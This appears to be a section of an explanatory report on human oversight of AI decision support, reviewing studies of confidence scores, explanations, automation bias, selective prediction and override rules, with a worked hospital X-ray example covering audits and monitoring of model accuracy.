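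In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) handed a question to a human expert when the model's chain of reasoning was unusually long. For the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, handing over 7.5% of difficult mathematics problems cut the error rate on the problems the model still answered from about 3% to 1%. The same method did not improve results for OpenAI's o3.

They assumed the expert never makes a mistake. If the expert were wrong on 20% of the problems handed over, the combined error rate would be 0.925 × 1% + 0.075 × 20%, or about 2.4%. At 25%, it would be about 2.8%, the same as for the model alone.

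### Advice from several AIs at once

A hospital could also show a doctor several models' answers and let the doctor decide. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw advice with short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the cases. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

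With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The typical participant in the dating task would have done slightly better by copying a single AI every time.

The number of AIs mattered less than whether they agreed. The table shows what participants with three AIs did when their first answer differed from the majority's:

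| Task | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: AIs split | Switched to a right answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to a right answer: AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimous advice corrected more mistakes but also led participants to abandon more right answers. Some of this deference was reasonable, because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed. But participants also described feeling pressure, including one in the dating task who "felt I had to go along" with the majority.

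When one of five AIs dissented, the majority had less influence on participants in the reoffending and dating tasks. For reoffending, participants who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 38% of the time, compared with 67% when all five agreed. When the AIs split three to two, participants became less confident and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy.

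The participants weren't specialists, and a doctor with more time and more at stake might be better at resisting a wrong majority. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views prominently. That can't help when every model makes the same mistake, so the hospital also needs to know how often its models are wrong when they all agree.

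## What do people do when they are shown these signals?

The rule for handing over a case compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of the person who would decide instead. But a doctor who has seen the model's recommendation, perhaps with a confidence score beside it, may read the X-ray differently than they would have alone. The hospital therefore can't use their separate accuracies to work out how well the two will do together. It needs evidence on how people respond to the signals.

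Earlier research gives little reason to assume that people can tell good advice from bad. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results: people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was more accurate.

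Most of those AIs were classifiers that predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in their later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers many more experiments. There, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied too much between experiments for either average to predict what will happen in a particular hospital.

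### Confidence against accuracy on similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested confidence and local accuracy side by side. They asked 272 people recruited online to judge from a short table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 10 practice judgements and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was right.

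One group worked without the AI. The other four saw the recommendation of a random forest that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One of these groups saw nothing else, and another also learned beforehand that the forest was right 80% of the time. A third saw the forest's confidence in each recommendation. The last saw the forest's accuracy on similar people, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. The researchers calculated this local accuracy by training a decision tree to predict where the forest would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the forest was right about the current person's group.

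The table gives each group's average score. The other columns show how often a typical participant would accept the AI's recommendation, worked out from the study's regressions for a 37-year-old who got 8 of the 10 practice cases right:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Accepted when AI right | Accepted when AI wrong, signal low | Accepted when AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
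| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| With local accuracy | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% |

Only the groups shown confidence or local accuracy did significantly better than the group without AI, and the gains were small: 1.8 and 1.4 more correct decisions out of 40, respectively. Copying every recommendation would have given 32 correct decisions. The confidence group beat that by one decision and the local accuracy group by about half of one. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them more willing to accept its recommendations in general, but it couldn't help them tell which ones to reject.

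The AI made eight errors in the main task. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that both signals were below 80% for four of these errors and above 80% for the other four. When the signals were below 80%, showing them led people to reject more of the wrong recommendations, as intended. When they were above 80%, the odds of accepting an error were 2.8 times as high when people saw the AI's confidence, and 1.9 times as high when they saw its local accuracy, as when they saw the recommendation alone. The difference between the two signals was not statistically significant.

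The same team later presented these results to a medical audience in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). The abstract calls local accuracy "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the data support a weaker claim. In such cases, local accuracy may mislead people less than confidence does, but it still misled them more than no signal did. As the abstract reports, local accuracy improved decisions and stating overall accuracy did not. However, confidence improved decisions at least as much as local accuracy did.

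The experiment also couldn't test cases where confidence is high but local accuracy is low, which is when local accuracy should be most useful, because the researchers matched the two signals. In the invented hospital, a doctor who saw that the model was right on only 70% of images from the new machine would have a reason to doubt its recommendation despite its 90% confidence. The participants also didn't see how accurate people like themselves were on similar cases, so they couldn't compare the model's accuracy with human accuracy when deciding whether to override it.

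The wording of an accuracy figure can also affect how many errors people make. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one kind of sample. In the first phase, participants who had read that the AI was 20% wrong made errors on 13% of those samples. The error rate was 20% among those who had read that it was 80% correct, and 29% among those who had read neither. The warning didn't appear to affect performance when the AI's advice was right.

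### When a confidence score doesn't improve decisions

People usually respond to confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. In other work the paper reviews, hedged wording made people less likely to accept AI answers but did not make people more accurate.

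A displayed score can also change how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, whether or not they saw an explanation. A doctor's certainty after seeing the model's score is therefore not an independent check on the model. If the hospital wants a second opinion, it has to ask for the doctor's reading before showing the score.

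*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the best kind of support depends on the task. The first task used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made participants more confident.

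They then gave 100 other people ten difficult puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Participants without AI solved 24.6%. Those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether they saw only its answer or also a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option. The differences between these four kinds of support were not significant. Participants who saw probabilities scored highest, at 60.5%, but copying all of the AI's answers would have scored 60%.

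Participants who saw probabilities replaced 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers with the right one, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations. But they chose the AI's answer in only 75.8% of the cases where it was right. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on these decisions would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the participant's answer otherwise.

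The rule would have corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than the participants did, 31.2% instead of 37.5%. Its advantage came from keeping 95.0% of the AI's right answers. The probabilities contained useful information, but people used it badly, mainly by rejecting answers they should have accepted. The calculation reuses the responses of only 20 people, so it may overstate what the rule would achieve with a new group.

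For questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the results were quite different. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Agreed when AI right | Found the right answer when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
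| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Probabilities seem to have made participants slightly more doubtful of both right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve. The AI's own explanations were the only support that raised participants' accuracy above the 60% they could have scored by copying its answers. This is probably because readers can check a written argument against the text of the question but have nothing to check a percentage against. Participants who saw explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

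In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time, so these teams did better than the players or the AIs could have done alone.

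The confidence scores contributed little to that success. They did not strongly predict whether a team switched to an AI's answer. A researcher who noted the reasons players gave on video found that confidence accounted for 2.2% of decisions, and those decisions were right only 52.3% of the time. Players relied far more on agreement between the two AIs and on their own knowledge. When they followed their own knowledge, they were right 92.4% of the time.

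They had good reason to ignore the scores. Different entrants had built the 16 AI systems, and 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by confidence was hardly better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

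Much of the gain probably arose because Gor and colleagues commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. They also observed the players without experimentally varying the confidence scores, so better-calibrated scores might have had more influence.

### Can people learn to correct a misleading score?

An operator who works with the same model for months might learn that it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second, saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was, then decided whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

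The AI was right half the time in every group. One group saw sensible confidence scores, while others saw scores that were too high, too low or reversed, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right. All the groups improved over 50 trials:

| Confidence scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
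| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. In effect, they had learned to use a higher threshold. The reversed scores were much harder to learn to use, and 44% of that group were still right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed came to ignore the scores rather than continuing to trust high ones.

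Every trial in this experiment ended with immediate feedback, which real operators rarely get. A doctor who misses a fracture may learn of the mistake weeks later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback. They also made the confidence scores unusually informative. A perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time, and few real models separate their right and wrong answers well enough to allow that.

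The trivia players learned under more natural conditions, though they also found out quickly whether an answer was right. When their two AIs disagreed, their rate of choosing the correct one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. On another type of question, an AI could answer without consulting its team and could lose points if it was wrong. Teams could silence an AI they distrusted, and its recent accuracy influenced that decision most. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing AIs, but 73% of the decisions to do so came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points.

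Physicians in another experiment received feedback after every patient and still did not correct the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of the patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

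The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct figure was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, although the correct figure was zero.

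The physicians' own choices may have helped hide the error in the first experiment. Given how often they used the drug in each group, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. A physician who noticed only how many recovered in each group would conclude that the AI was right, even though the difference arose because the physician had given the drug to more of the first group. To discover the error, the physician would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Participants in the dot experiment did not have this problem, because their decisions did not affect what they saw.

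Vinas and colleagues showed the physicians no confidence scores and did not tell them whether anyone had tested the AI. The disease was also unfamiliar, so it was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first. But the experiments suggest that a hospital should have someone count a model's mistakes, rather than rely on doctors' impressions to detect that it has become unreliable for some patients.

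### What happens to professionals when the AI is wrong?

In a related experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods gave participants a percentage rather than a label. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated how worried they were about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes drawing attention to relevant data, or both.

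The researchers measured how much more participants worried about patients heading for an emergency than about other patients. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that this measure was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that nurses no longer distinguished emergencies from other patients, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the patients who were safe.

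Without the AI, nurses easily handled some patients the algorithm struggled with, but a misleading percentage led them to misjudge those same patients. Automation bias is most harmful in such cases, because people lose their advantage over the AI when an override would have helped. The notes made little difference when the percentage was also shown, even when they pointed to data that contradicted it. The AI Frontiers article attributes this to a change in how nurses thought about the patients, rather than to laziness or a conscious choice to leave the decision to the AI.

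The experiment had far more students than qualified nurses. Its most extreme results also come from the cases where the AI was most wrong, so they don't show how much harm such a system would do over an ordinary month, which would depend on how often it makes mistakes like these.

### Does it help to hide unreliable predictions?

A system could try to avoid the damage a misleading number does by hiding its answer when it is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that when the answer is hidden, people decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine.

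The clinicians treated simulated patients, based on real ones, who were struggling to breathe. Such patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none of them, and each condition needs a different treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100. It always showed all three scores to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it hid scores that might do harm and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

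The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. To make the system less perfect, they also hid some right ones, which made up about 11% of all the hidden predictions. The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions where the AI's prediction was one of those selected for hiding:

| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
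| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the mostly wrong predictions increased both unnecessary and missed treatments. Hiding these predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, 11 percentage points more than when they worked without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

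Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. This second explanation wouldn't apply at the invented hospital, where the model gives only one answer per X-ray. In an earlier conservation study with one answer per case, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, abstaining did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

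Experience with such tools may make a difference. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, the share of missed treatments rose by 13 points when the AI abstained. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one, the share rose by 2 points, and overall accuracy fully recovered. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

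Two features of the experiment limit what a hospital can infer from it. A real system can't reliably detect which of its predictions are wrong, so it would leave some harmful ones on the screen and hide more good ones. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. Still, a hospital that uses its doctors' accuracy without AI to decide when the model should abstain may be using the wrong figure. It should measure how accurate they are when they see on the screen that the model has abstained.

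### Which signals helped, and whom?

Numerical signals most clearly helped people without special training who judged incomes and received feedback after every decision. Compared with seeing only the recommendation, seeing the model's confidence raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, local accuracy by 2.5, and stated overall accuracy by 0.6. These gains are uncertain because Behzad and colleagues tested the scores for significance only against the group that worked without AI, which they had recruited separately. Showing probabilities brought no significant improvement on the puzzles or the law school questions.

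Explanations had the largest effect of anything added to the AI's answer, 24 points on the law school questions, but they had no effect on the visual puzzles. They seem to help when people can check the reasoning themselves, which is also when people least need a confidence score.

Most of the evidence on professionals is about harm. Hiding predictions that were nearly all wrong raised clinicians' accuracy by 5 points compared with showing them. Their accuracy was still 7 points lower than without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. None of the experiments with clinicians tested whether a confidence score or a local accuracy figure helps them decide when to override a recommendation.

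None of these experiments tested a warning that a case was far from the training data. *Confirmation bias* reports that in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, people who received AI advice on unfamiliar cases did no better than the AI alone. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful to participants, but improved their decisions little and may have reinforced their biases. A distance warning might do better by prompting a doctor to look for growth plates, or it might lead the doctor to reject good readings of children's X-rays. The hospital would have to test the warning on its own doctors to find out.

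## How should an override rule be set and checked?

An override rule has to use doctors' accuracy when they can see the AI's output, since that output changes how they read an X-ray. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), an economics paper, builds a rule from this accuracy and tests it on people who took no part in setting it.

### Comparing people with the AI at each probability

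The method suits yes-or-no questions. For each case, the AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes. If it decided alone, it would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. This probability is 80% when x is 0.8 or 0.2, and 50% when x is 0.5.

V(x) is the share of cases that people decide correctly after seeing x. Under the rule, the AI decides when max{x, 1 − x} exceeds V(x), and people decide the other cases.

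Suppose the invented hospital's model puts the chance of a fracture at 0.9, and doctors who see that figure are right on 86% of such X-rays. They would be right on 90% if they accepted every recommendation, so their overrides do more harm than good and the AI should decide. If the model instead puts the chance at 0.6 and doctors are right on 75% of those X-rays, the doctors should decide, because the AI is right on only 60%.

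A perfectly rational doctor would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer whenever they had no better basis for a decision. Letting the AI decide alone therefore raises accuracy only where people make poor use of its advice.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which other cases the AI handles. If that holds, a hospital that already displays the model's probabilities, and later learns the diagnoses, can estimate V(x) from its records. It can then predict how well other rules would work without trying each one.

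### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 Americans online to each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia articles. About two thirds of the statements were true. Participants saw the recalibrated probability that GPT-4o, then a leading model, assigned to each statement. They could also look up facts, and earned 35 cents for every right answer.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%, but their relative accuracy varied widely with the AI's probability. When that probability was 0.5, people were right on 62% of the statements. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than they would have by copying the AI's answer. The best rule therefore left people only the statements in between, a little under half of the total.

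In September, 2,000 other people each judged eight statements under each of five policies:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
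| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's uncertain assessments accounted for only 0.2 points of this, which could be chance. When the AI's assessment was between 0.33 and 0.69, people's accuracy, V(x), stayed between about 62% and 69%, so the exact assessment made little difference.

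When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability helped by about 3.5 points, because they also saw its confident assessments. Showing the probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage, so a hospital that requires a human decision for every patient may lose nothing by using the simpler display.

Hiding the AI's confident assessments would have made participants less accurate overall, even if it had made them try harder. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 0.5. But the assessments also helped them answer correctly. For example, if the AI gives 42 statements a probability of 0.24 and 58 a probability of 0.81, people who see these figures are right on about 73% of the first group and 79% of the second, or 76 of the 100. If they saw only the average probability, 0.57, they would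 be right on about 64.

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results, though two missed by more than chance would easily explain. People without the AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. People who saw the AI's probability for every statement scored 1.2 points lower than the July group had under the same policy. They each judged more statements, which may have made them hurry.

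A hospital that measured only its doctors' unaided accuracy would make larger errors. On statements that GPT-4o rated below 0.40, people working without it were right 61% of the time, and people who saw its low rating were right 73% of the time.

The hospital can't use V(x) from this experiment either. Participants lost accuracy mainly because they overrated the information they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. An earlier study, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that radiologists instead judged their own readings sensibly but gave the AI's too little weight, so V(x) could have a different shape for them.

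### What changes when the AI improves?

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's assessments without running the experiment again. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. These are their estimates for 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
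| Best rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements the best rule gives to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the best rule still sends about one statement in seven to people, but this adds less than half a point to the model's accuracy. Most of those statements have probabilities close to 0.33 or 0.69, where people and the AI are about equally good. Letting people decide everything would now make the results 3.4 points worse than using the AI alone. A policy of human review that slightly improved on the AI in 2024 would have made results worse two years later, even with no change in the reviewers.

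The estimate assumes that people do as well on the statements that are hard for Sol as they did on those that were hard for GPT-4o. That seems optimistic, because a statement that a stronger model can't settle with a web search may be hard for people too. Errors in the reference answers also limit the conclusions. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

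Fact-checking from public sources also gives people few advantages over a model with web access. But a doctor who can press on the bone learns things that even a perfect reading of the X-ray would miss, so the hospital's best rule might leave more cases to people.

### Using both signals in one rule

The rule so far uses only the AI's probability, but a designer can estimate V(x) separately for different kinds of case. The hospital could do this for images near to and far from the training data. In the invented results below, doctors saw the model's recommendation and both signals before deciding:

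| Group | X-rays | AI accuracy | Doctors' accuracy | Expected right, AI | Expected right, doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and confident | 700 | 96% | 90% | 672 | 630 |
| Near and unsure | 150 | 65% | 75% | 97.5 | 112.5 |
| Far and confident | 100 | 80% | 85% | 80 | 85 |
| Far and unsure | 50 | 50% | 60% | 25 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 87.5% | 85.8% | 874.5 | 857.5 |

If the AI decides the near and confident images and the doctors decide the other 300, the expected number of right answers is 672 + 112.5 + 85 + 30 = 899.5, or 90.0%, which is better than either could do alone. The doctors are right on 90% of the near and confident images but should still leave those to the AI. They should decide the far and unsure images, even though they are right on only 60% of them.

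The table also shows how much each signal contributes. A rule using confidence alone would give doctors the 200 unsure images and get 89.5% right. A rule using distance alone would give them the 150 far images and get 88.5% right. Adding distance to confidence gains only five right answers per 1,000 X-rays, all from the far and confident group.

Handing a radiologist the images that are far from the training data but that the model reads confidently may not be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a wrong reading cost 20 times as much as a radiologist's time, so handing over an image was worthwhile only if it raised accuracy by more than five percentage points. The doctors' lead on these images is exactly five points, so the hospital would break even.

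### How many cases does the hospital need?

The hospital also can't be sure that the five-point lead is real, because it has only 100 images that are far from the training data and on which the AI is confident. Suppose the doctors and the AI are both right on 70 of them and both wrong on 5. The doctors alone are right on 15, and the AI alone on 10. Only these last 25 images help show who is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 25 would be like a coin toss, and 25 tosses give 15 or more heads about 21% of the time.

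The 95% confidence interval for the doctors' lead runs from about −5 to +15 points. The hospital would need about 780 images that are far from the training data, and on which the model is confident, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true lead of five points, assuming the same rate of disagreement. At 100 such images per 1,000 X-rays, it would have to collect 7,800 X-rays.

The evidence is much stronger for the near and confident group. With 700 images, the margin of error is less than three points, well below the AI's six-point lead. The doctors' ten-point lead on near and unsure images is borderline, and their lead on far and unsure images, based on only 50 cases, could easily be chance.

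Dividing the images into more groups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. If the hospital compared doctors with the AI in 20 groups where neither was better, it could expect one group to show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The hospital should choose its groups for medical reasons, such as age or plaster casts, before looking at the results.

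The hospital might reasonably let doctors read every image that is far from the training data but for which the model's confidence is high, until it has collected enough of them. At worst, the doctors would override a few correct answers, and their readings would supply the missing data. Hospitals that use the same model could also pool their images, though each would still have to measure its own doctors' accuracy.

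### Routing by risk in breast screening

A Swedish trial has tested a routing rule on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, software rated each examination's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

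| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would increase the rate of cancers missed at screening that then appeared before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do, but did not establish a decrease. ecancer also reports that, in an interim analysis, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

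The software sorted the examinations by risk of cancer, which is neither confidence nor distance from the training data. A confidence rule would reduce human attention when the model had high confidence that cancer was present, whereas the Swedish rule increased it. A high risk score also doesn't imply high confidence. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, scoring the risk of each from 1 to 10. With the older of two versions, only 5.4% of the examinations that scored 10 had a cancer that radiologists had found at screening. But those examinations, a tenth of the total, contained 87% of all such cancers. Giving high-risk examinations a second reader therefore directs the extra work to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

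The trial is good evidence that a hospital can cut human reading without missing more cancers. It is weaker evidence about any particular signal, because it didn't compare routing by risk with another way of routing, or separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. It also didn't test the AI alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. ecancer lists further limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

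The design is still worth copying because the researchers compared the whole new arrangement, including the people, with the one it would replace. The hypothetical hospital could do the same on a smaller scale by using its override rule on randomly chosen days and its old procedure on the others.

### Keeping the rule accurate

The invented table applies only to one model, one set of patients and one group of doctors, so the hospital has to build a table from its own recent X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. It should set the thresholds on one part of the data and check the rule on another, because the thresholds that work best on one set of images partly reflect chance patterns in that set.

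Once the rule is in use, the hospital stops learning about the cases the AI decides. In the near and confident group, the AI is wrong on 28 of 700 images. If an update or a change in patients doubled that number, the doctors might not notice, since they no longer read those images.

Random audits fill this gap. Someone picks accepted recommendations at random, and a radiologist reads the images without seeing what the AI recommended. If the hospital audits 200 images from the near and confident group, it should find about 8 mistakes at the usual error rate of 4%. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 90%, the same as the doctors', the audit should find about 20. A hospital that investigates whenever it finds 14 or more would raise a false alarm in about 3% of audits and would catch the fall more than nine times in ten.

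Smaller audits can be falsely reassuring. If the hospital checks 50 images and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

The hospital should also log every override, along with the model's version, both signals, the doctor's reason and the eventual diagnosis. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If all mistakes are equally serious, overrides therefore help only when more than half of them are right. For example, if doctors reversed 60 recommendations and were right on 25, they removed 25 mistakes and added 35. The hospital can also calculate the share of overrides that were right for each group of images and each reason doctors give.

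The hospital never learns some patients' outcomes, and the missing ones aren't a random selection. It should therefore actively follow up a random sample of overrides rather than count only the patients who return.

In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make similar recommendations for military AI systems that propose targets. They want the US Department of Defense to require auditable logs and to make a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement. They point out that the department's main directive on lethal autonomy doesn't cover systems that only advise, and they warn that people who repeatedly defer to an AI may lose the ability to judge cases themselves. If that happened at the hospital, the doctors' accuracy would fall and the rule would give them too many cases. Audits help here too, because they keep doctors reading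 ordinary X-rays unaided and show whether their accuracy is slipping.

The memo also calls for operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. That is understandable when a mistake can kill civilians, but careful review takes time, which is limited. The invented rule sends doctors 300 of every 1,000 X-rays. If they have time for only 150, they should start with the images that are near the training data but have low model confidence. Reading those 150 adds 15 right answers, compared with 10 for the 150 images far from the training data. If the hospital sends all 300 anyway, the doctors may rush, and the accuracy figures in the table would then no longer apply.

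A software update is the clearest reason to estimate everything again. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of their breast-screening AI on the same mammograms. The newer version was better overall, and gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Of those 737 cancers, 58 rose to 10, but 11 dropped below it. Among 200 cancers that appeared after a clear screening, 23 rose and 24 dropped. A clinic that gave every examination scoring 10 a second reader would select a different and slightly larger group of women after the update.

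The same goes for changes in patients and staff. A hospital needs new figures for both the AI and its doctors if it starts treating children or replaces experienced radiologists with trainees. Even without an obvious change, it makes sense to repeat the measurements on a fixed schedule. The fact-checkers' accuracy differed by more than a point between July and September, although the AI, task and recruitment method were the same.

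### What European law requires

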